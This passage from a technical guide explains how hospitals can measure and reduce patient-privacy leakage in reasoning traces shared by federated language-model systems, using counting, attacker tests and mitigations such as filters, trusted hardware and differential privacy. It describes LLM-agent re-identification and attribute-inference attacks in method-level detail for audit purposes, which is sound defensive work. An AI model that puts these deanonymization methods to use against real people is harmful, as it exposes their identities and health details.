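| Is in their sixties | 1 in 8 | 7,500 |
| Has myasthenia gravis | 1 in 2,500 | 3 |
| Was in hospital on the night of the storm | 1 in 100 | 1 |

The trace shows that at least one such patient exists. The expected number of people who fit is therefore 1.02, which is that patient plus a 1% chance for each of the other two. Multiplying the last two rows would give 0.03 because it ignores the evidence from the trace. A neighbour who knows somebody who fits can be about 98% sure that this person is the patient.

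### Counting the people who fit

Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, automate this arithmetic. They write the number of people who fit a text as

k = n · P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

where n is the population and each factor is the share of people with one detail among those who already have the earlier ones. The conditions matter. Myasthenia gravis is more common in older people, so an auditor who used a rate for all ages, say 1 in 5,000, would count 1.5 patients instead of 3 and overstate the risk. The opposite error is more dangerous. Few 25-year-olds have Parkinson's disease, and multiplying the two overall rates would give far too many people who fit.

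BRANCH uses a language model to put the details in a convenient order, turn each into a question about population statistics, and estimate the answers. Its estimates were within a factor of five of careful human estimates for 73% of texts. This accuracy is useful for distinguishing a thousand people from a million, but less useful near the usual limit of k = 5, where an estimate of 5 counts as correct if the true number is anywhere from 1 to 25.

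As Zheng and colleagues explain, k = 1 means that someone who knows these details about a person could recognise them. It doesn't mean that anyone on the internet could name the patient. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) uses the term "pseudo-reidentification" for the stage before recognition, when a pattern singles out one record but nobody has yet linked it to a name.

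The count also depends on the assumed population. *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (Hu, Yu and Wang, 2026) presents DR-SL, which cleans a user's text on a local device before a cloud model receives it. Among test texts with quasi-identifiers, 17% to 21% matched fewer than five people when the reference population was unevenly distributed, as real town populations are. With large, uniform populations, the share was at most about 5%.

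Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, apply a simplified BRANCH to chatbot queries. From 40,000 opening messages, they collected 166 in which people disclosed something about themselves, often without any standard identifier. They then had small local models rewrite queries before a remote model received them, and scored the results as

log₂ k / log₂ 400,000,000

on a scale from 0 to 100, with 400 million as a rough number of English speakers. On a separate test set, Llama 3.1 8B, one of FERA's client models, scored 94 after Li and colleagues had tuned its prompts, although its rewrites still leaked 36% of the listed identifiers.

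A score of 94 corresponds to about 130 million people, but some queries may still fit only one person, because the score is an average of logarithms. Ninety-four queries that fit everybody plus six that fit one person each would give the same score. Li and colleagues also suspect that their estimator sometimes uses the full population when it finds no public statistics for a detail. An unusual detail, such as a night on a ventilator during a storm, could then count as harmless. A hospital should instead report how many messages fit fewer than five people and have someone check the details that have no statistics.

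### Tests with an attacker, and what to compare them with

Counting assumes that a reader notices every detail and can look it up. To test what a reader can do in practice, the auditor can give the outgoing messages to a language model acting as the attacker.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | True facts that the messages don't state | Share of facts guessed correctly | The same guesses without the messages |
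| Re-identification | Outside data about possible patients, and the true identities | Share of patients named correctly, and share of names that are correct | Picking from the same candidates without the messages |
| Membership inference | Traces written with and without each patient's file | Correct detections and false alarms | Detections no more frequent than false alarms |
| Semantic matching | The original files and a model as judge | Share of facts in the file that the messages support | The same facts judged against a trace written without the file |

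The measured leak can depend heavily on the baseline. If 85 of 100 patients don't smoke, an attacker who always answers "non-smoker" is right 85% of the time without reading anything. An attacker who reads the traces and is right 87% of the time has gained two percentage points from them.

Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, separates these effects with the formula

accuracy = L · R + G

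Here L is the share of questions whose answers the published record supports, R is the attacker's accuracy on those questions, and G is the share of all questions that the attacker answers correctly by luck. Al Ameen tested six systems, four of them language models, on 128 questions about each of 16 invented companies. Always giving the most common answer would have been correct in 479 of 1,842 cases (26%), which accounted for most of every system's score. For 56 of the 128 questions, no system ever gave a correct answer.

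For a federated client, the most informative baseline is the EDPB's comparison with and without a person's file. The attacker guesses the patient's diagnosis first from the query and a trace written without the file, then from the query and the real trace. If the guesses are correct in 38% of cases without the file and 46% with it, the file added eight percentage points to the attacker's accuracy. Comparing the real trace with the query alone would also count the effect of the model's general medical knowledge as leakage from the file. The attacker should have the same background knowledge in both runs, such as what a nurse at Eastfield knows about the port.

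A low score is ambiguous because L · R is small both when the messages reveal little and when the attacker reads them badly. Al Ameen addresses this by planting some facts in plain words and checking whether the system recovers them. An auditor could do the same with hints, for example by adding a sentence about the storm to a test trace and asking the attacker for the month. If the attacker misses the planted hints, its failure on the real traces is only weak evidence that they reveal little.

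### Inferring what a trace doesn't state

Staab, Vero and colleagues drew attention to attribute inference with *Beyond Memorization* (2024), in which language models worked out people's locations, occupations and incomes from scattered clues in their writing. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of attack to test software that removes personal details from text.

Krčo and colleagues drew 100 records from US census data and had GPT-4.1 write medical appointments, chatbot conversations and meetings around them. Each text contained five quasi-identifiers, such as birth date, occupation and state. All but the texts that only hinted at details also contained one direct identifier, such as a phone number. After each tool had cleaned the texts, the researchers used a separate prompt to have GPT-4.1 guess the details. They counted a person as re-identified if the attacker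 recovered the direct identifier, or if the correct guesses gave more than a 20% chance of picking the right person from the US population, the same limit as k-anonymity with k = 5.

| Tool | Details stated plainly | Details in unusual forms | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Microsoft's Azure service | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with a prompt from Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |
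| Average of all tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

The last column is the closest to the trace about the storm. The tools lowered the rate by an average of only four percentage points. With one tool the rate rose to 37%, but the increase is probably noise in a sample of 100.

Even the 32% for uncleaned text may understate how many people a better reader could identify. Krčo and colleagues chose only records whose five details would pick out the right person with a probability above 90%, so a reader who caught every hint should have identified nearly everyone. Either GPT-4.1 missed many hints or some were too faint for any reader to catch. The rates also don't apply to ordinary text, because the records were selected this way.

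*RAT-Bench* makes a good argument against relying on a tool's recall, which gives every detail equal weight. A tool that always removes a person's sex but misses the exact birth date can score well and still leave most people identifiable. An entity audit's leakage rate has the same weakness unless the auditor also counts how many people fit the leaked details.

The attacker in the test should know the local area. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a Malaysian version of the benchmark, prompts the attacker to reason from a Malaysian context. Quayside's auditor could give the attacker the dates of recent storms, the main employers and the nicknames of local streets.

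Attribute inference can work without any text. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, studied AI agents that run on a user's own machine and research questions on the web. An observer of the network, such as an internet provider, sees only which sites the agent visits and when. An agent visited 70 to 140 sites per question, and from this pattern the attack recovered over 73% of the prompt's purpose and subject matter, by the researchers' own measure. Over several sessions, it inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits. If a hospital's client searches the web before it answers, an audit should include its network traffic.

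### Finding the patient in outside data

A further test is re-identification, which means trying to name the person a text describes. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a description of each person to a language-model agent with web search. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost one to four dollars. These people had not been hiding their identities, so truly anonymous users should be harder to identify. In a test on partly redacted interviews with scientists, the agent seemed to identify 9 of 33, though nobody could confirm those matches for certain.

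Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to forum accounts. With 1,000 candidate accounts, their attack found 68% of the matches at 90% precision, and with 89,000 it still found 55%. The size of a port's population would therefore do little to prevent a match. In another test, they linked two sets of film comments by the same person. The attack succeeded for 3.1% of people whose sets had one film in common and 48.1% of those with at least ten. Over repeated rounds, several traces that draw on one patient's file could similarly make that patient easier to identify.

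Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested what identifying information remains after a tool masks names and similar entities. They generated 822 interviews from public facts about real people, so they knew whom each interview described. The five best attackers identified 47% to 48% of the people. Wen and Li then used Presidio to mask the entities in 143 interviews that at least one attacker had already solved, which changed only 0.42% of the characters. Kimi K3, the most successful attacker, still identified 85.3% of the people, compared with 97.2% before masking. Most of the identifying information was in ordinary phrases, such as a role combined with a project and a period of time.

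An attacker can make such guesses much more useful by keeping only those the model is confident in. Only 18% to 45% of the names proposed by the six strongest models with web search were correct. When Wen and Li kept only the names the models marked as high-confidence, 89% to 97% were correct. An audit that averages over all guesses would hide this higher accuracy. Wrong names matter too, because a neighbour might attribute the ventilator, or a more embarrassing illness, to the wrong person.

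The interviewees had all published facts about themselves. Most patients haven't, but they can still be at risk. *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticises HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule because it was designed for tables and ignores the links between a patient's identity and the details left in a clinical note after identifiers are removed.

A hospital that tests with invented patients can also invent the outside data, since a search engine can't find people who don't exist. This data could include a register of 60,000 residents, a few hundred newspaper items and some social media posts. The attacker then has to match traces to names in the register. The test leaves out what real neighbours know, but it puts no real patient at risk.

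### Detecting whether a file was used

Membership inference can reveal sensitive information even if it recovers no text. If a trace about myasthenia gravis shows signs of drawing on a particular person's file, that person probably has the disease.

*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) points out that such tests usually examine a trained model. A hospital can adapt them to generated text because it controls both the model and the files. For each of 200 patients, the auditor tosses a coin to decide whether the patient's file stays in the test database, then runs a query that would normally retrieve it. The attacker receives the trace and some facts about the patient, and guesses whether the file was in the database. Differential privacy limits how well an attacker can make this guess.

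Suppose 100 files were present and 100 absent, and the attacker detects 30 of the present ones with five false alarms. Its accuracy is

(30 + 95) / 200 = 62.5%

This looks only slightly better than a coin toss, but the attacker is right in 30 of the 35 cases (86%) where it says a file was present. Reporting detections and false alarms separately shows the danger to those 30 patients.

Outside the test, the attacker rarely starts from even odds. If the detection rate is six times the false-alarm rate, one positive result would raise a neighbour's suspicion from 1% to only about 6%.

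### Comparing meanings

Semantic matching uses a language-model judge to check whether the messages support facts from a patient's file, even if the wording differs. The FederatedSkill audit used this method.

Xin and colleagues built such a test for cleaned datasets. It splits each original record into single claims and gives the attacker three of them, reworded, as things an acquaintance might know. A semantic search finds the cleaned record that best matches them. Llama 3.1 8B then rates how far that record supports each claim in the original, five times per claim, and the most frequent rating is used. After Azure's software removed personal identifiers from a set of medical cases, 74% of the original information could still be inferred. Artificial records from a model trained on the originals without differential privacy still revealed 48% of the information.

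The cases come from medical exam questions, and much of their information describes symptoms, which a cleaned medical record is supposed to keep, so the 74% isn't the share of secrets that leaked. A record of a different patient with the same disease would also support some of the claims.

An auditor can handle both problems by labelling the private claims first and also running the judge on a comparison trace written without the file. Suppose the port patient's file contains ten private claims. If the real trace supports four and the comparison trace supports one that the query already implied, the file contributed three. Unlike the tests of FederatedSkill and Federation over Text, which tried to rebuild the whole input, this method shows the auditor which facts leaked.

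### A weak attacker gives only a lower bound

Like an audit of differential privacy, a test with an attacker can prove that a leak exists but cannot rule one out. Someone with a better model, a better prompt or more local knowledge may succeed where the test attacker failed. For this reason, Xin and colleagues describe their scores as a lower bound on leakage.

Hu and colleagues show how little a failed attack proves. For a private fact S with V equally likely values, an attacker who names the right value with probability p after reading the message D shows that D contains at least

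I(D; S) ≥ log₂ V − H₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(V − 1)

bits about S, where H₂(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. With 100 possible values, the whole secret is 6.64 bits. A 90% success rate proves that at least 5.5 of them leaked. A 5% success rate proves that at least 0.06 bits leaked, which is compatible with almost no leak, or with a complete one that the attacker couldn't read.

Test results depend heavily on the choice of attacker. On the same 143 masked interviews from AgentDoxx, GPT-4.1 Mini identified 5.6% of the people without web search and 26.6% with it, while Kimi K3 identified 85.3%. A hospital that had tested only with GPT-4.1 Mini without web search would have concluded that the masking worked.

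This is awkward for a data-local system, which would naturally test its traces with a model on its own machines. In DR-SL, a local model checks whether it can still extract private values from a text before the text leaves the device. Hu and colleagues measured how much this check misses.

| Text | Local model | Stronger cloud models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290 uncleaned texts | 49.0% of private values | 67.0% | 18 points |
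| 70 cleaned texts that the local model had approved | Upper limit just under 5% | 43% and 49% | About 44 points |

A hospital has to measure the gap on text that has been through the same cleaning, rather than measure it once and add it to every local result. Adding the 18 points from uncleaned text to the 5% limit would give 23%, about half of what the cloud models found. A different local model wouldn't have helped much either. On uncleaned text, two local models extracted 53% and 56%, while a strong cloud model extracted 78%.

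Nearly all the cleaned texts still contained private values word for word, about three per text, because the software had replaced some mentions and overlooked others. When Hu and colleagues asked the local model to list every personal value in 30 such texts, it found 99% of them. It had missed them earlier because the attack prompt asked about one attribute at a time, and it often answered "unknown". A plain string search would have found them too. The larger gap, 44 points, therefore reflects the prompts more than a model's ability to combine clues. After a program deleted all the remaining values, the cloud models' score fell to zero, but the scoring counted only exact values. The gap for a trace like the one about the storm remains unmeasured, and AgentDoxx suggests it could be large.

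Asking the same attacker model more questions limits the role of chance in its answers, but doesn't show what another model could find. DR-SL requires at least 75 questions per text because, with no correct answers, the upper end of the Wilson interval is z²/(n + z²), which is below 5% at n = 75.

Giving an attacker more background knowledge can lower its measured score. When Hu and colleagues gave the local model statistics about the subject area, its success on uncleaned text fell from 57% to 50%, because it answered "unknown" more often. Refusals also lower the score. Krčo and colleagues kept GPT-4.1 as their attacker partly because GPT-5 often refused to guess personal details. When Wen and Li told their attackers to protect privacy, average accuracy fell to 21.6%, but in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it. An auditor should therefore count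 refusals separately, try several prompts and models, and report the highest score.

The strongest attacker models usually run in the cloud, so testing real traces with them discloses those traces to another company. If FERA's server already uses that company's model, the test adds no new recipient, but the company still receives any trace that fails before the test can identify it. It is safer to test real traces with local models and use the cloud models only on traces about invented patients, cleaned in the same way as the real ones.

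### How often to repeat the tests

A leak test's result goes out of date when attackers improve, even if the hospital changes nothing. On the masked interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini with web search, a model from April 2025, identified 26.6% of the people. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 79.0% at its highest reasoning setting and 69.2% with reasoning off. Wen and Li call this a qualitative shift within roughly a year. Part of the difference comes from comparing a small, cheap model with a more capable one. If the rise had been steady, it would have averaged about ten percentage points every three months.

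An annual audit is therefore too infrequent. Repeating the attack tests every three months seems reasonable, with an extra run whenever a much stronger model appears or the hospital changes its model, prompts or cleaning software. At Lermen and colleagues' price of one to four dollars per person, re-identifying 40 test patients would cost $40 to $160 for each attacker. Each run should include both the previous attacker and the new one. If the old attacker's score stays the same and the new one's is higher, the stronger attacker has raised the risk even though the traces haven't changed.

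The auditor should also rerun the tests on traces from earlier rounds. The server, the model company and the other hospitals may have kept the trace about the storm, and anyone who obtains it in two years can analyze it with the models available then.

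## Reducing leakage before text is sent

A hospital that finds leaks in its traces can change what it sends or limit who can read it. The table ranks the main options from weakest to strongest guarantee. The last two are hard to rank against each other because trusted hardware limits who can read a message, while differential privacy limits what any reader can learn from it.

| Option | What it promises | Typical failure |
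|---|---|---|
| Instruction to leave details out | Nothing firm | The model repeats a detail anyway |
| Privacy rules for each client | A language model will treat listed kinds of detail as the client wishes | No rule covers the detail, or the model misses it |
| Redaction and placeholders | Listed strings won't appear | The rest of the story identifies the patient |
| Filter that blocks or rewrites | Text that fails a test won't leave | The test misses a leak |
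| Sending only an answer | A fixed limit on information per message | Many queries add up |
| Trusted hardware | Only approved software can read the messages | The software's output names the patient |
| Differential privacy | A limit on what anyone can infer | The budget runs out, or the definition omits something |

### Instructions to leave details out

The easiest measure is to instruct the model in the prompt to write general advice and omit anything about individual patients. The model can ignore this instruction, but it probably helps, since FederatedSkill's patches, written under such an instruction, revealed about 5% of sensitive details, compared with 52% for plain summaries.

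Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, tested a similar instruction against an attacker. They told Qwen 2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, to paraphrase European Court of Human Rights judgments in a way that protected privacy. People had already labelled the names, dates and other personal details in the judgments. The attacker knew which model wrote the paraphrase and had the whole judgment except for one kind of detail, such as the names. It chose correctly among five candidates 62.7% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Removing the labelled details before the model read the text lowered the attacker's success rate to 27.7%.

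A nurse at Eastfield knows far less than this attacker, but it still seems much safer to keep a name out of the model's input than to tell the model not to repeat it. Quayside can remove names and record numbers from its worked examples once, before any query arrives. In Leaky Thoughts, anonymising the reasoning lowered the assistants' utility by about eight points, but those assistants needed personal data for their tasks. Quayside would probably lose less, because advice on antibiotics rarely depends on a former patient's name.

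### Privacy rules for each client

In PFedMA, Li and colleagues let each client keep its own rules about what information may leave. Each rule names a category of information, an action, a level of abstraction and a priority. The action HIDE replaces a detail with a placeholder, and ABSTRACT replaces it with something more general. After the client's model writes a response, a language model applies the rules and leaves everything else unchanged. Quayside might hide names and abstract occupations, so that "a harbour pilot" becomes "a transport worker".

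Clients also learn rules from one another. Suppose Quayside finds a ferry's name that no rule covers. It writes a new rule, keeps the original and uploads a generalised version, such as "hide the names of vessels". The server shuffles the rules it receives in that round, counts how many others closely resemble each one, and distributes those with the most matches. If a round produces only one new rule, the server accepts it without any matches.

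A client that already has a similar rule compares the two by a score:

score = relevance + (successful uses − conflicts) / times triggered

Relevance runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the rule fits the client's past work. Conflicts are uses that clashed with a local policy or the task. Suppose Eastfield has a rule that hides all occupations. Its relevance is 0.6, and its 20 uses include 15 successes and five conflicts, so it scores 1.1. A shared rule that Eastfield has never used can score at most 1, so Eastfield keeps its own. This protects local preferences, but it also makes an established rule hard to replace with a better one.

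PFedMA scored 78.9 on average across six benchmarks, compared with 76.3 for Fed-ICL. The gains were smaller on the two medical benchmarks, at 1.9 and 0.5 points. Much of the improvement probably comes from another part of PFedMA, which chooses which clients to ask in each round. In the privacy test, a case counted as a leak if the output let someone infer at least one sensitive item. PFedMA leaked in 26.7% of cases and the next best system in 32.6%, so Fed-ICL's rate was at least 32.6%. A single agent leaked in 43.4% of cases.

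A system that leaks in more than a quarter of sensitive cases needs other protection too, and Li and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee. Each client's outgoing message also includes how often it triggered each shared rule. If a rule about HIV status triggers at Quayside, this count reveals to the server that a response there contained such information.

### Redaction, placeholders and generalisation

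Redaction software replaces listed strings regardless of what the language model does. Quayside can reuse the list of private details from its entity audit. Searching for them takes almost no compute, but the rest of the story can still identify a patient, as it did for most of the masked interviews in AgentDoxx.

The choice of replacement strongly affects how useful the text remains. For DR-SL, Hu and colleagues compared several replacements on 160 requests for medical, banking, travel and legal help. A language model scored each version 1, 0.5 or 0 according to whether it still supported essentially the same advice as the original.

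| Treatment of private details | Usefulness | Private values that strong attackers extracted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 77% to 79% |
| Generalised, for example to an age band | 0.43 | 0% |
| Placeholder | 0.23 | 0% |
| Random value of the same type | 0.19 | 5% to 6% |

Two of the paper's authors rated 40 of the requests without knowing which treatment the text had received. They preferred generalised text even more clearly, at 0.49 against 0.14 for placeholders. Random values seem the worst choice for a hospital because a false age or dose looks like a real one.

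The zeros cover only exact values, not combinations of details. The usefulness scores also underrate FERA, because every quasi-identifier in this test mattered to the task, whereas the pilot's job has no bearing on another patient's antibiotic.

### Filters that block or rewrite a trace

A filter inspects the finished trace just before it is sent. Ahrend and colleagues compared five filters on text from six models. Their risk-weighted score combines recall and precision, and weights mild risks at 1, medium risks at 3, and credit-card and social security numbers at 9.

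| Filter | Recall | Risk-weighted score | Leaked tokens left per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 41% | 0.63 | 24.8 |
| Simple word-based classifier | 32% | 0.31 | 11.7 |
| GLiNER2 (NER model) | 56% | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| o4-mini as judge | 49% | 0.68 | 20.1 |
| Claude Opus as judge | 85% | 0.74 | 2.3 |

Claude Opus found the most details, but GLiNER2 was better at catching the riskiest ones. The best filter depended on which model had written the text. Opus scored highest on text from Llama, Mixtral and Qwen3, GLiNER2 on text from o3 and Opus itself, and the hand-written rules, by a narrow margin, on text from DeepSeek-R1. GLiNER2 was the most consistent, with a lowest score of 0.62, compared with 0.26 for Opus.

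A hospital shouldn't rely on the weighted score. Names, sexes, job titles and company names each have a weight of 1, out of a total of 37, so a filter that missed all four could still score 33/37, or 0.89. Missing the pilot's job would barely lower the score, although his job is what identifies him.

Both judges ran on outside companies' servers, so a hospital that used one would have to send every trace to another company to check whether the trace was safe to send. GLiNER2, with only 205 million parameters, is small enough for a hospital to run on its own hardware.

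A filter can also check that a cleaned trace is still useful, as DR-SL does. Hu and colleagues ran a second test with 120 requests in which about 40% of the private details mattered to the task. They released a generalised text only if attackers could extract almost nothing and its usefulness was at least 0.5. All 30 banking requests passed, but only 14 of the 30 medical ones did. At the medical rate, a hospital with 600 traces a day would have to send 320 to a human reviewer. DR-SL's full procedure, which revises and retests each text, took 203 seconds per text on a desktop computer, or about 34 hours of computing for each day's 600 traces.

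Blocking a trace can itself reveal information. If Quayside sends nothing whenever its filter finds a harbour pilot, the server's operator can infer that there is one. Gaikwad (2025), in *AVEC*, proves that a fixed rule for sending or withholding can't be differentially private if changing one sensitive word can change the decision. Reversing some decisions at random would make the rule differentially private, but at ε = 1 the filter would have to reverse 27% of its decisions and so release traces it had meant to block. AVEC, which Gaikwad tested only in simulation, can tolerate these reversals because it also randomises the sensitive words in everything it sends. A hospital that doesn't randomise those words could replace a blocked trace with one written without the private files, which makes the block harder to notice.

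### Sending only an answer

Quayside could also send only "choose another antibiotic", without its reasoning. If the hospitals pick from a list of four answers, each message carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, whatever the model has read. This limit covers only the answer, so the hospital also has to leave out confidence scores and send its replies at fixed times.

Sending only an answer can preserve much of the benefit of private examples. In *Private PoEtry* (2026), a language model without examples chose the right label 65% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset. With 25 examples and no privacy measures, it was right 81% to 92% of the time.

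The drawback is clear in the warfarin query, where the hospitals would approve co-trimoxazole by two votes to one without the other two seeing Quayside's argument, which should have changed the result. One compromise is to let each hospital add a reason from a public list, such as "known interaction with warfarin". With 1,000 possible reasons, this adds about ten bits, too few to tell a patient's story. It works only for reasons already on the list.

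### Why secure aggregation doesn't fit free text

Secure aggregation lets a server add up the clients' numbers without seeing any of them. Suppose each hospital votes 1 to approve the antibiotic or 0 to reject it. Each pair of hospitals first agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its vote and the other subtracts. All sums wrap around to 0 at 1,000.

| Hospital | Vote | Secret numbers | Sends |
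|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate | 1 | + 412 + 87 | 500 |
| Eastfield | 1 | − 412 + 650 | 239 |
| Quayside | 0 | − 87 − 650 | 263 |

The three messages look random, but they add up to 1,002, which wraps around to 2. The server learns that two hospitals approve but can't tell which two. *DP-Hype* (2025) uses this method when federated clients vote on settings for training a model. It also adds noise to the totals, and its privacy guarantee holds only if the server never sees an individual client's votes.

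The method doesn't work for traces because adding them together doesn't produce readable text. Software could turn each token into a number and add the three traces position by position, but nobody could recover an argument from the totals. Embeddings can be added, and their average gives a rough idea of what the answers have in common, but FERA's server couldn't use that average to check a chain of reasoning.

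With cryptography, a whole language model can in principle run on encrypted text. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes this as computationally demanding in practice for generative models and uses trusted hardware instead.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) hides a program's data even from the machine's owner. It can also prove to a remote client which program it is running, a process called attestation. If FERA's server ran in a TEE, the hospitals could encrypt their traces so that only the approved merging program could read them.

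Google uses this approach to study how people use generative AI on their devices. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes the system, which was already in production:

1. Each device encrypts its data and attaches a list of the processing steps it allows.
2. An open-source key service, itself in a TEE, releases the keys only to those steps.
3. A language model in a TEE reads the data and fills in a structured summary.
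4. Another step combines the summaries into differentially private statistics.

Raw data leave the device in encrypted form, so this system isn't data-local. It may still protect users better than a data-local system whose operator reads every trace. The hardware is meant to hide individual summaries from Google's staff, and differential privacy limits what the published statistics reveal. The design suits questions about many people, such as what they commonly use an assistant for. It would suit FERA less well, because FERA's merged answer may depend on one hospital's argument.

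A TEE also doesn't control what the approved program writes. If the merged reasoning mentions the harbour pilot, Eastfield will read about him even if the hardware kept Quayside's trace secure. The hospitals still have to trust the chip's maker and inspect the program itself. Gaikwad proves that a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of a program's settings can't certify privacy, because two programs can have the same settings and treat the data differently. Apple, Google and Meta all run language models for phone users in this kind of hardware, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026), but their guarantees and openness to outside inspection vary.

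### Differential privacy for an answer

A hospital can give a real guarantee for a short answer by holding a noisy vote among its own files. *SnapAudit* (2025) sets out the algorithm, which Quayside could use as follows:

1. Assign every patient at random to one of 40 groups, with all of a patient's records in the same group.
2. For each group, give the model the query and that group's most relevant examples, and have it choose an answer from the list.
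3. Count the votes for each answer.
4. Add random noise to every count, and send only the answer with the highest noisy count.

The pilot's file can affect only his own group, so it can move at most one vote from one answer to another. The noise has to be large enough to hide that change, which requires a standard deviation of about 5.3 votes per count for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The next table shows how often the noise would reverse the result.

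| Votes | Chance of sending the losing answer |
|---|---|
| 31 to 9 | 0.2% |
| 24 to 16 | 14% |
| 8 to 2, with only ten groups | 21% |

Noisy voting works well for a large hospital with a clear majority, but badly for rare cases. A dangerous interaction that appears in three patients' files can change at most three of the 40 votes, and the noise would usually hide that change. This follows from the privacy guarantee, since a vote that one patient could easily swing would reveal that patient. Each query also adds to the privacy loss, and after 100 such queries on the same files the total ε is about 14.

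*Private PoEtry* replaces plain votes with the model's probability for each answer, which preserves information about the model's confidence, and reports significantly higher accuracy than noisy voting. A coding mistake can void any of these guarantees, so a hospital should test its own software. *ContextLeak* (2025) tests for leakage by planting a canary among the examples and measuring how much the output shifts.

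*Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the idea to free-text answers. The model writes one answer per group, using both public and private examples, and a differentially private procedure finds clusters of similar answers. The model then chooses among the clusters' representatives. Copying a representative word for word from a private answer would break the privacy guarantee, so a hospital that adapts this method should take its representatives from the public answers.

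### Differential privacy for a whole trace

The simplest way to make a longer text private is to replace each sensitive word at random. In AVEC, a word from a list of k possible words survives with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

With 1,000 drug names and ε = 5, the right drug would stay in the text only 13% of the time. Medical advice written this way would be useless and probably dangerous.

DP-Fusion instead limits how much private words can influence each new token. Software first labels the private details and makes a public copy of the file with those details blanked out. To choose each token of the trace, DP-Fusion then does the following:

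1. It runs the model on the public copy, which gives a probability for every possible next token.
2. It runs the model again with the private details included.
3. It mixes the two sets of probabilities, giving the private set as much weight as it can while keeping the mixture within a fixed distance of the public set.
4. It picks the next token at random from the mixture.

Suppose the trace so far reads "A harbour", and the model gives "pilot" a probability of 0.1% from the public copy and 90% with the private details. DP-Fusion measures the distance between the mixture p and the public probabilities q by

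D = ln Σ p² / q

and applies the same limit in the opposite direction. At the strictest setting that Thareja and colleagues tested, D may not exceed 0.01. If "pilot" competes with only one other token, the private set gets a weight of about 0.35%, and the chance of "pilot" rises from 0.1% to 0.42% instead of 90%. Where the two sets agree, as they probably would on "choose another antibiotic", the mixture changes nothing.

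Thareja and colleagues tested DP-Fusion on the court judgments with the same attacker. Perplexity measures how badly a method's probabilities predict the original judgment, with 1 being a perfect score.

| Method | Perplexity | Attacker's success (chance is 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase with a privacy instruction | 1.03 | 62.7% |
| Labelled details removed first | 1.46 | 27.7% |
| DP-Fusion, strictest setting | 1.46 | 26.0% |
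| DP-Fusion, loosest setting | 1.43 | 29.3% |
| DP-Prompt, an older method that randomises every token | 8.44 | 28.7% |

DP-Fusion preserves the text far better than the older method at a similar level of privacy, but its benefit over plain redaction is slight. A language-model judge preferred DP-Fusion's paraphrases to redacted text 45% of the time at the strictest privacy setting and 56% at the loosest.

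The formal guarantee is also weak, with ε between 16 and 66 at δ = 0.001. Part of that comes from how Thareja and colleagues calculate it. For a single group of private details and a trace of T tokens, their formula gives

ε = 2DT + ln(1/δ)

where D is the distance limit. A 100-token trace at the strictest setting has ε = 2 + 6.9 = 8.9. The 6.9 would remain even if the private details had no influence at all, so the true ε may be lower. A tighter calculation would help, but a hospital can't claim a value that nobody has proved.

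The guarantee covers only the details that the software labels, and Presidio missed 3.9% of those it should have labelled in these judgments. If it missed "harbour pilot", the words would stay in the public copy and DP-Fusion would not limit their effect on the output. The guarantee also doesn't hide whether Quayside has the pilot's file. To hide that, a hospital could treat each retrieved file as one private group, as Thareja and colleagues do with retrieved documents that may contain malicious instructions. But the search that selects the files would still need protection, because removing one file brings another into the model's input.

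DP-Fusion runs the model m + 1 times per token when there are m groups of private details. The runs can happen in parallel, so the delay is small if the hospital has enough hardware. *Federation over Text* describes DP-Fusion as compatible with its traces but leaves formal guarantees to future work.

### Choosing for the three hospitals

In the first case, the hospitals trust the server. They own the network, its staff may lawfully read patient information, and the merging model runs on the network's machines. The remaining risks come from the other hospitals, the doctors who ask questions, and anyone who steals the logs.

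Each hospital should then remove direct identifiers from its worked examples, tell its model to generalise, and search every trace for names, dates and jobs from the retrieved files. GLiNER2 can look for details that the list missed. Quayside would send this:

> "Co-trimoxazole slows the breakdown of warfarin, so the blood becomes too thin. A patient on the same two drugs bled within days. Choose another antibiotic."

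The server can use the case as evidence when it weighs Quayside's answer against the other two. Before it returns the merged reasoning, it should delete the second sentence and keep the explanation and the advice. It should also delete the three traces once the query is closed. Differential privacy would be a poor choice because 600 traces a day would soon use up any reasonable privacy budget.

Now suppose an outside company runs the server, and its staff are curious and can write queries. Removing names is no longer enough, since the staff could ask about the pilot directly and compare the answers over many rounds. If the hospitals want to keep sharing reasoning, the merging program should run in a TEE, using code the hospitals have inspected and a model that can run inside the TEE. The program should return only general explanations. The hospitals should keep their own filters, because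 the company's staff can still read the final answers. They should also accept only queries from an agreed list.

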